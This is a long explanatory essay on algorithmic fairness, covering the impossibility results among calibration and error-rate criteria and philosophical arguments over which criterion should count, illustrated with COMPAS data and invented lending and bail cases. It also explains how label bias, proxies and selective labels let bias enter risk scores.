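The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Base rates of 50% and 30% give x = 1 − y for one group and x = 3/7 × (1 − y) for the other. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome must score 100% and everyone else 0%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them.

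When groups have equal base rates, a court can always meet the three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score, but that score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score that meets the conditions may not exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the most accurate score may still violate the balance conditions.

The result does not depend on how the estimates are made. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must then have at least one of three faults: its estimates are too high or too low for one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

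Demographic parity also conflicts with the other two families. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages differ whenever the base rates do. Under equalized odds, the gap between the shares of each group flagged equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). When base rates differ, this product is zero only if the court flags people with and without the outcome equally often, in which case the flag carries no information. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three families.

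Their result concerns the whole score, and a single threshold can meet some combinations of criteria that the whole score cannot. A court could flag 20% of group A and 20% of group B with a PPV of 60% in each, which meets demographic parity and predictive parity. But among the people it did not flag, 48% of group A and 23% of group B would have the outcome, so "low risk" would mean different things in the two groups.

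*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) shows that if equalized odds holds, the departures from demographic parity and predictive parity add up to a fixed total when both are measured as quantities of information. Reducing one therefore increases the other by the same amount.

### Why the spread of risk matters

Different base rates are enough to cause unequal error rates, but error rates can also differ between groups with the same base rate if risk is distributed differently within them. Suppose two more groups of 1,000 both have a base rate of 30%, and a court uses calibrated scores to flag anyone with a predicted risk of 40% or more. In the first group, everyone has a risk of 30%. The court flags nobody, so the false positive rate is 0% and the false negative rate is 100%. In the second group, half the people have a risk of 10% and half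 have a risk of 50%. The court flags 500 people, 250 of whom do not have the outcome, so the false positive rate is 36% and the false negative rate is 17%.

An error rate depends on where the threshold is, how many people are above it, and how far above it they are. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. A high false positive rate may mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, which would be discrimination, or only that more of its members have high estimated risks, and one cannot tell which from the rate alone.

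Researchers illustrated the point with the Broward County data, using their own model of the risk of arrest for a violent offence. Of the defendants, 21% of those who were Black and 12% of those who were white were arrested for such an offence. The model ranked people by risk about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. With a single 25% risk threshold, the false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants.

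Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the model less accurate. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk. This moved more people below the threshold and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants. That rate matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The people still above the threshold were no longer the riskiest ones. Equal false positive rates therefore don't prove that a score is equally informative about both groups.

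A change in policing could have a similar effect. If the police began arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and the courts released them all, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, because the same number of people would be wrongly detained out of a larger total.

Setting a different threshold for each group can equalize one error rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score for two groups, the first with a base rate of 50% and the second with a base rate of 30%. At any shared threshold, the first group has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, equal to the first group's. The court now wrongly flags more people in the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off.

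### How close can a score come?

Few people would object to a gap of one percentage point, so it matters whether the criteria still conflict when small gaps are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it rules out little. If each condition may be off by 5% in relative terms, either the groups' base rates must be within about 32 percentage points of each other or people with the outcome must have an average score of at least 68%. Most real pairs of groups would meet the first requirement, so for them the theorem does not rule out a score that satisfies every condition to within 5%.

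A tighter limit is available if the score is exactly calibrated. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that at least one of the two balance gaps must be as large as

(gap in base rates) × (1 − (y − x))

where y − x is the distance between the average scores of people with and without the outcome, in either group. In the table of 1,000 people, those averages are 38.8% and 20.4%, so the distance is 18.4 points. That invented tool has an AUC of about 0.75, which is better than COMPAS managed. If the base rates were 20 points apart, a calibrated score of this quality would have a balance gap of at least 16 points. To get both gaps down to 5 points, the distance would have to be at least 75 points, far beyond what such a tool achieves.

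Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They allowed the false positive rate, the false negative rate and PPV each to differ between groups by a few percentage points, and used a computer to count the combinations that satisfy the identity. If no difference is allowed, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal. If each measure can differ by up to 5 points, there are many solutions as long as the base rates are less than about 20 points apart. Solutions are most common when both base rates are near 50% and PPV is high.

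They then looked for solutions in five real datasets. For 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a sensitive trait, they checked whether they could select a set of people that nearly met all three criteria without lowering PPV. Only three combinations had no solution for any size of selection. In the Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found a solution at every size they tried. They found none in Ukrainian results for a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students.

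These results show only that suitable sets of people exist. The computer selected the sets using outcomes that were already known, but a lender has only the application. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make such a selection.

The conditions can be demanding for the two invented groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. If all three measures may differ by up to 5 points between the groups and PPV in group A stays at 60%, the court must miss at least 79% of the people in group A who have the outcome. If it instead keeps missing 40% of them, PPV in group A has to rise to about 82%. Flagging very few people makes near-equality easier, as Bell and colleagues also found, but a court that wants to catch most future offenders cannot do this.

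In *Maximal Fairness* (2023), Defrance and De Bie worked out which of six common fairness measures can hold together. They found 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which no further measure can be added. Another approach applies different criteria to the score and to the decisions based on it. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, a calibrated score can support yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. Those decisions would still fail predictive parity if the base rates differed, because the identity linking error rates, base rates and predictive value applies to them too.

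*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If borrowers or defendants respond to the rule, a designer may be able to choose one that gives both equal error rates and predictive parity. The identity implies that an imperfect rule can satisfy both criteria only by making the base rates equal or by never flagging anyone mistakenly. The paper proves that such rules exist in a model of behaviour, but it provides no evidence that a court could find one.

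### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that some gap is unavoidable, but it does not justify the size of any particular score's gap, which may be larger than it has to be. On ProPublica's original figures, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, if PPV and the false negative rate were equal across the two groups. The actual ratio was 1.9. The groups' different false negative rates more than account for the remainder, and the theorem does not show whether a better tool would have reduced it.

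The arithmetic also takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it holds even if part of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than offending.

A conflict between statistical criteria does not prove that fairness itself is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu, who say that treating it as proof is "mistaking the map for the territory". Corbett-Davies and Goel read the theorems as conflicts between criteria that were already flawed. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. These objections have merit, but a court that cares about both wrongful detention and the meaning of a score still has to choose between the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend how to choose.

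Meeting several criteria would not show that a score was fair, either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove, in the theorem that gives their paper its title, that two groups can pass any finite list of such tests while their data still differ, in which case some further test would fail. This can happen even when the base rates are equal. The result has limited practical importance because the further test may measure something nobody has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision being made.

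## Which fairness criterion should count?

No criterion is generally accepted, but some have stronger arguments than others. Calibration within groups is the best-supported requirement for the score itself, although a lender can meet it and still discriminate. Unequal error rates are a good reason to look for unfairness, but they do not prove it. Criteria about individuals come closer to the complaint that a refused borrower or a jailed defendant would make, but nobody has found a neutral way to apply them.

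Most people in the debate accept that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. They disagree about whether like cases are people with the same risk score or people who will behave the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the principle can support either side of the COMPAS dispute.

Two invented people will help to compare the views. Ruth is a 30-year-old Black woman who wants a car loan. She has paid her bills on time for years, but she lives in a neighbourhood where many borrowers default. Leon is a 22-year-old Black man with two earlier arrests, and the police have just arrested him for shoplifting. Ruth would repay the loan, and Leon would not be arrested again if released, but the bank and the judge cannot know that. The bank refuses Ruth, and the judge detains Leon.

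Leon's court uses a calibrated score and detains anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and his is 60%. He belongs to group A from the previous section. That group has a base rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 40%, compared with 30% and 17% for group B.

### Coins in two rooms

The best-known argument for calibration works by elimination. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) tests eleven statistical criteria on a prediction that is obviously fair. Any criterion that a fair prediction fails cannot be necessary for fairness.

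In the example, each person gets a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm ignores the rooms, reports the chance on each label as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could be expected to predict better.

Each room holds 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The other figures are not:

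| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who got tails | 31% | 48% |

Every criterion on the list fails except calibration. Room A has mostly clear cases and room B has close calls, so the same fair method makes more mistakes in room B.

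The example shows that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a prediction unfair. The implications for people are less clear. Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land, but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a response that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that the label on a coin gives that coin's own chance, while Leon's 60% comes from records of what other people did.

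Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But calibration can force a developer to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B has a 30% coin. Then a score can be calibrated only if it depends on the room. If calibration and blindness to group membership cannot both be necessary for fairness, Hedden is inclined to give up blindness.

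### Calibrated and still discriminatory

A lender can use a calibrated score to discriminate on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood in order to exclude minority applicants. Suppose Ruth is one of 2,000 people who apply to her bank from two neighbourhoods:

| | Good payment history (10% default) | Poor payment history (35% default) | Overall default rate |
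|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 900 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Southside | 600 | 400 | 20% |

Most Southside applicants are Black and most Northside applicants are white, but within each neighbourhood the two races default at the same rate. The bank makes $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,700 on a default, so it expects to profit only from people whose risk of default is below 15%.

If the bank scores people by neighbourhood alone, everyone in Northside gets 12.5% and everyone in Southside gets 20%. That score is calibrated for both races, but it leads the bank to refuse Ruth and 599 other good risks in Southside while lending to 100 people in Northside with a 35% risk. A score based on payment history would also be calibrated, and the bank would lend to all 1,500 people with good histories. Its expected profit would rise from $50,000 to $150,000. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that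 an inexperienced developer can unintentionally do similar harm by leaving out an important predictor.

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects more generally to the common defense that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and the estimated risk depends on which one the bank uses. Ruth's risk is 20% if the bank groups her with Southside residents and 10% if it groups her with people who have a good payment history. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

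Hu illustrates it with people who all have a score of 8, in eight groups of equal size. The table gives the share of each group with the predicted outcome:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. A 20-year-old white woman's risk is 80% if she is grouped with white people, 67.5% if she is grouped with women, and 70% if she is grouped with young white women. Developers can check more groups, but only a perfect score is calibrated in every possible group, because the people any other score got wrong form a group in which it is not calibrated.

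Hu is right that calibration by race does not guarantee Leon an accurate score, but leaves open that calibration may be connected to fairness in some other way. The check is still useful. If a court found that a score of 60% corresponded to a 45% chance of arrest for Black defendants, it could correct the error. One check is not enough, as the COMPAS ratings of women and Hispanic defendants showed.

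In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) defends base rate tracking, a criterion from an earlier paper. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. This is weaker than calibration, since all calibrated scores meet it and some uncalibrated scores do too.

Hu reproduces Eva's original example, in which an algorithm gives drivers a risk of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. The true risk of young drivers is 3.75% whatever their credit, while that of old drivers is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. If the four combinations of age and credit are equally common, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same base rate, and Eva judges the algorithm fair to both. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver,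 and will take little comfort in knowing that old drivers with bad credit do better than they should.

Base rate tracking would also fail to protect Ruth if the bank swapped her score with that of a bad risk from her own group, since the group's average would not change. Eva accepts this and recommends combining base rate tracking with other group criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions base rate tracking for a different reason: it requires different average scores wherever base rates differ, but fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring differences in risk, as when airports screen every passenger's bags.

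### Do unequal error rates matter?

Leon could complain that 40% of the people in his group who would not have been arrested again go to jail, compared with 17% in group B. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that this complaint is based on a mistake, and explains why with the example of a class with two sections.

Every paper in the class deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 A papers and 10 B papers, and section 2 has 10 A papers and 20 B papers. In both sections, one in five of the grader's Bs goes to a paper that deserved an A. The grader gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them by mistake. The false positive rate, which is the share of A papers that get a B, is therefore 10% in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, a section 2 student with one of the mistaken Bs, protests that his section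 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the grader would have applied the same rubric to his paper there. If a gap between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain about the gap, and the gap alone does not make the procedure unfair. Filbert could even have reason to prefer the section with the higher false positive rate. If the grader were harsher in section 1, so that three of the 12 Bs there were mistakes, section 1 would still have the lower rate (15%), but Filbert should prefer section 2.

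Equalizing false positive rates can also require strange decisions. If a city used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest, it would have to set a higher threshold for Black applicants to equalize the rates. It would then turn away some Black applicants who were at the same risk as white recipients.

The argument works well for Filbert because he would have the same paper in section 1. Leon, however, might not have the same record if he belonged to the other group. If the police arrest Black men for things they overlook in white men, a white Leon might have a shorter record and a lower score. Leon would then have a reason to prefer the other group. But that complaint is about how he got his record, and the error rates are only a clue to that. Long allows that a high false positive rate can matter indirectly, for example if detaining many harmless people damages a whole community.

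Others give errors a larger role. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is usually about what the judge does. Hellman proposes comparing the balance between false positives and false negatives across groups. On ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Babic and Johnson King (2025), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that a decision-maker should care equally about each group. They treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

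They are right to treat the ratio only as evidence. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the algorithm uses the same cut-off for every coin. The result can also depend on whether one divides rates or numbers of people. In Leon's court, the ratio of the rates is 1.0 for group A and 0.4 for group B. But the court makes 200 mistakes of each kind in group A and 120 in group B, so the ratio of the numbers is 1.0 for both. The COMPAS ratios differ between the groups either way (1.5 and 0.8 by numbers), which makes a stronger case for investigating.

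According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The coin example is not a counterexample to this view because, although the algorithm is less accurate in room B, nobody could improve it and the people there are not disadvantaged.

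The criterion also fits Ruth's case. Scoring by neighbourhood puts 600 of 1,000 Southside applicants on the wrong side of the threshold, compared with 100 of 1,000 in Northside, and the bank could correct both sets of errors by looking at payment histories. The criterion is harder to apply when better predictions for one group mean worse predictions for another, because someone then has to decide how large a loss is unreasonable.

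### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend a simpler rule, at least as a starting point. A decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and apply it to everyone. Under this rule Ruth gets her loan, because the best estimate of her risk is 10%. Leon stays in jail unless better information lowers his estimated risk from 60%.

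The most accurate estimate of risk may need to use protected traits, so ignoring them may cause unfairness. Women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin is among the places that have adopted separate tools for men and women. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a similar problem in medicine. If doctors used a diabetes model that left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening from which they could expect to benefit.

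Long shows where a threshold comes from. If correct decisions are equally good and only mistakes have a cost, the best threshold is

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

For Ruth's bank, the threshold is 300 / (300 + 1,700), or 15%. Leon's court uses a 50% threshold, which counts a needless detention and a missed arrest as equally bad. A judge who thought a needless detention was twice as bad as a missed arrest would use a threshold of 67% and release Leon.

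Mistakes may also harm some groups more than others. Long argues that if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, a court may need a higher threshold for detaining them. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. A single threshold is therefore a sensible default only where mistakes harm everyone about equally.

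Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness treat bias as a departure from the decision-maker's own goal, such as profit. By that standard, the bank wrongs Ruth only because it passes up a profitable customer. Kasy would instead judge a lending rule by how it changes the welfare of the people it affects, usually with extra weight for those who are worse off. The bank would have to consider, for instance, whether Ruth can keep her job without a car.

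This objection is stronger against a bank, which bases its threshold on its own profits, than against a court, which is already supposed to consider the harm to defendants. Acting on it would also replace one disputed number with another, since somebody must decide how much extra weight to give the worse off.

### Treating similar people alike

Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a fair algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Eva states the rule as a limit on how far two people's scores may differ. In a simple version,

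|score of x − score of y| ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task in question, from 0 to 1. If Ruth and another applicant are 0.05 apart, their predicted risks may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Given a suitable measure, this would catch the swapped scores that base rate tracking misses.

The difficulty is choosing d. Ruth and a Northside applicant have the same payment history but scores of 20% and 12.5%. If d depends only on payment history, the two applicants are identical, and their different scores break the rule. If d also depends on address, they may be far enough apart for both scores to be acceptable.

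Eva considers several ways to decide which applicants are similar. A developer could use machine learning to find the traits that best predict default, but somebody would have to check that second algorithm for fairness, and equally accurate models may rely on different traits. The applicants could choose how they want the bank to compare them, but some would have no preference, and others might pick a measure that hides racial bias. A panel of people could judge who is similar, but Fleisher, whom Eva quotes, warns that its members would bring their own prejudices. All of these methods require someone to first make a moral judgement about which differences may count.

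Eva concludes that group criteria are better, since base rates readily measure how similar two groups are. But somebody has to choose the groups, and that is also a moral judgement. The single-threshold view can be seen as a version of Dwork's rule in which two people are similar if their estimated risks are similar. This makes similarity measurable, but it also means that Ruth counts as similar to any careless borrower whose estimated risk is 10%.

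### If Ruth had been white

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. Under this criterion, a score is fair to Ruth if it would have been the same had her race been different. Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how race affects the other facts about a person. A researcher uses Ruth's record to estimate the things about her that her race did not affect, changes her race in the model, and calculates what her record and score would have been.

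If the researcher changes only the recorded race, any score that leaves race out will pass. The test is useful only if the researcher also changes what race has influenced. If Ruth had been white, she might have grown up in Northside. Leon might have had one earlier arrest instead of two. If that would have lowered his risk from 60% to 45%, his score fails the test, and he can complain, as Filbert could not, that he would have gone home if he had been white.

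It is hard to say exactly what the researcher should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether anyone can separate race or sex from the traits that go with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of those traits are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. One of their examples is studying mathematics, which people steer boys towards and girls away from. If race works the same way, there may be no white Ruth who is otherwise the same person.

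Weinberger replies that researchers can study the signals of race instead. That makes sense of experiments in which lenders receive identical applications under different names, but it is little help with a score that never uses the name. In practice, two researchers with different causal models could also reach opposite verdicts on Leon's score, and the available data may fit both models.

### A loan and a jail cell

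How much an error matters depends on what the decision-maker does with the score. If the court offered flagged people help instead of detaining them, Leon's group would have little reason to object to its higher false positive rate. A refused loan and a night in jail are both burdens, but there may be reasons to apply different fairness criteria to them.

One reason comes from a principle that Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose. Some features of people justify unequal outcomes, and people who are equal in those features should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. In lending, the relevant feature could be estimated risk, since lenders charge for taking risks. Ruth's complaint would then be that the bank estimated her risk badly. In court, one might say that only what Leon would do could justify jailing him. He should then have the same prospects as a harmless person in group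 B, as equal false positive rates require.

This is a good argument for paying more attention to error rates in court than in a bank, but it does not determine what the judge should do. Long agrees that an equal lottery would be fair if officials knew which people were harmless and had to exclude some of them anyway. But a judge does not know who is harmless, and can equalize the error rates only by applying different thresholds to people with the same estimated risk.

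*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration should matter more in one setting than another. Three tempting claims cannot all be true: that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing, that it is not unfair in the job market, and that the two settings do not differ in this respect. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same argument and concludes that departing from calibration may sometimes be acceptable when base rates differ. Such a departure is easier to defend in lending, because a bank that understates some applicants' risk to widen access to credit mostly loses profit, while a court that overstates a defendant's risk may take away that person's liberty.

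The stakes should also affect the threshold. Long notes that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as harming them, which is a reason for a court to require a much higher risk than 50% before it detains anyone. Ruth's loss is smaller, and she can try another bank unless they all use the score that rejected her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal becomes a moral concern when every lender relies on the same tool.

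## How does bias enter a score that never sees race?

Bias can enter through the outcome that developers choose to predict, uneven recording of that outcome, missing outcomes for some people, and inputs that carry information about race. Leaving race out prevents none of this, and sometimes makes scores worse for the group it is meant to protect. The size of the bias is harder to establish because the records usually lack the facts needed to measure it.

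Two law review articles made the argument well known. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that formulas built from past records can reproduce past prejudice without anyone intending it. They wrote mainly about hiring, and Barocas explained how this happens to the federal employment regulator in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, applied similar reasoning to the courts, arguing mainly that all prediction projects the past into the future. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, a competent prediction of arrest will be higher for Black people, whether it comes from a formula or a judge.

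### Choosing what to predict

To build a formula that finds "dangerous" defendants or "creditworthy" borrowers, someone first has to turn those words into something countable. Barocas and Selbst point out that there are usually several reasonable ways to do this, and that each may affect protected groups differently. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but settles for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this mismatch between what is measured and what the decision-maker cares about as one of the recurring faults of decisions based on predictions about individuals.

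Most court tools predict any new arrest. Mayson objects that the average arrest is for something too minor to be much help to a judge assessing danger. The choice of which arrests to predict also affects the gap between racial groups. In 2017, Black people were arrested nationally at about seven times the rate of white people for murder and robbery, and at least twice the rate for almost every other offence. Drunk driving was an exception, so a tool that predicted drunk-driving arrests would show a quite different gap from one that predicted robbery arrests. Mayson adds that white men commit a disproportionate share of large financial crimes, which the usual categories of "violent" or "serious" crime may leave out.

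Lenders face a similar choice about what to predict. A borrower who loses a job, falls three months behind and then repays everything with late fees usually counts as a "bad" when developers build a credit score, although the lender may have lost nothing. If people in one group have less savings to get them through a job loss, predicting late payment will produce a wider gap between groups than predicting the lender's losses.

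### Label bias

Even a score that predicts a sensible outcome can be biased if officials record that outcome unevenly. Label bias arises when the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest differs by group. In the usual example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, Mayson notes, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from a heavily policed group and 1,000 from a lightly policed group, and 30% of each group commit a new offence.

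| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of offenders arrested | 60% | 40% |
| People arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 12% |

A score that gave everyone in the heavily policed group 18% and everyone in the other group 12% would be calibrated within groups, because those are the shares of each group that police arrest. It would pass validation while showing a large gap in risk between two groups that offend equally often.

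The effect on decisions can be larger than six percentage points suggests. Suppose that half of each group has a 45% chance of offending and the other half has a 15% chance. The chances of arrest are then:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half | 27% | 18% |
| Lower-risk half | 9% | 6% |

A court that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would jail the 500 higher-risk people in the heavily policed group and nobody in the other.

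Suppose the developer uses only facts that separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, and none that reveal their group. The best prediction of arrest is then 22.5% for every higher-risk person and 7.5% for everyone else, so people with the same chance of offending get the same score. But an auditor who compared the scores with arrests would find that they underestimate arrests in the heavily policed group and overestimate them in the other. A developer who corrected this apparent error would reintroduce the bias.

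Small differences in policing could change whether COMPAS appears fair. In the corrected Broward County data, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants rated higher risk were arrested again. If everyone arrested had in fact reoffended, and police were 12% more likely to catch a Black reoffender than a white one, the same share of both groups would have reoffended. If the difference in policing were larger, the rating would have overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyses COMPAS and a Pennsylvania tool by varying the assumed bias in the arrest data and checking how the conclusions about fairness change.

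Label bias is probably a smaller problem in lending, because a lender knows who has paid. But lenders can influence the outcome they record. A high interest rate increases a borrower's payments, which can make default more likely, and a developer who later uses the loan records may see only the default. The problem is worse if a company trains a model on loan officers' past approvals instead of on repayment. Barocas and Selbst describe an equivalent problem in hiring. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may keep rejecting them.

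### How distorted are arrest records?

Defenders of risk scores reply that arrests for serious violence are a much better measure of offending than arrests in general. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the evidence for this view. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix of people whom police arrest for violent crimes. Several studies have found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than white ones. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

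Fogliato and colleagues then tested the claim on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
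| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These gaps are the reverse of those in the marijuana figures. If Black and white people committed equal numbers of robberies, these arrest rates would make white people look almost twice as likely to rob. A score built on such arrests could understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

Much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. Around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that residents who distrust the police may be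 less willing to help them.

This evidence supports the defenders on one point, since it gives no sign that police in these states were generally more likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones. But it does not show that violent arrests reliably measure violence. About three-quarters of recorded rapes led to no arrest, so a score trained on arrests may severely understate the risk that sex offenders pose. The data also leave out unreported crimes and cannot be used to identify arrests of innocent people. When Fogliato and colleagues used regressions to adjust for the details of each incident, the apparent effect of the offender's race changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they weighted more heavily.

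Scores that count minor offences may have a larger problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) studies people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. It uses national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest, for each type of offence and each combination of age, sex and race. Dividing the number of arrests by this rate estimates the number of offences, so 60 arrests at a rate of 20% would imply 300 offences. Racial bias in the risk scores looked fairly modest when judged by arrests, but worse when judged by estimated offending. The method assumes that national arrest rates apply in Harris County, and the contrast between Memphis and Nashville is a reason to doubt that assumption.

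*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data and finds a gap in recorded reoffending of 12% to 19%, depending on the method. The paper calls this a strong indication, though not proof, of bias in arrests. That overstates the evidence, because people who match on the recorded facts may still differ in ways that affect offending.

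Missed court dates are arguably a cleaner measure than arrests, because the court knows whether a defendant came to a hearing regardless of whom the police were watching. But Mayson notes that jurisdictions define failure to appear differently. A defendant who could not find childcare may also count the same as one who fled, so even an accurate record can be a poor measure of what the judge wants to know.

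### Outcomes that nobody observed

A court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases that person, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. This is called the selective labels problem. When a judge jails a harmless person, or every bank refuses a reliable borrower, there is no evidence afterward that the decision was wrong.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a score built from a prejudiced judge's cases can favor the group the judge treated more harshly. Suppose a group of defendants have identical files. Half bring family to the hearing and have a 10% chance of missing their court date, while the other half come alone and have a 40% chance. This split is the same for Black and white defendants, so the average risk for each race is 25%. A prejudiced judge releases all the white defendants, but only those Black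 defendants whose families are present. Among the people released, whose records are used to build the score, 25% of white defendants and 10% of Black defendants miss court.

A developer who did not know about the families would conclude that Black defendants were safer. If race could be inferred from the inputs, the score would favour the group the judge had treated harshly. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their basic model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting rule favours that group. Likewise, if a bank lent only to its best Black applicants, its Black borrowers would have an excellent repayment record.

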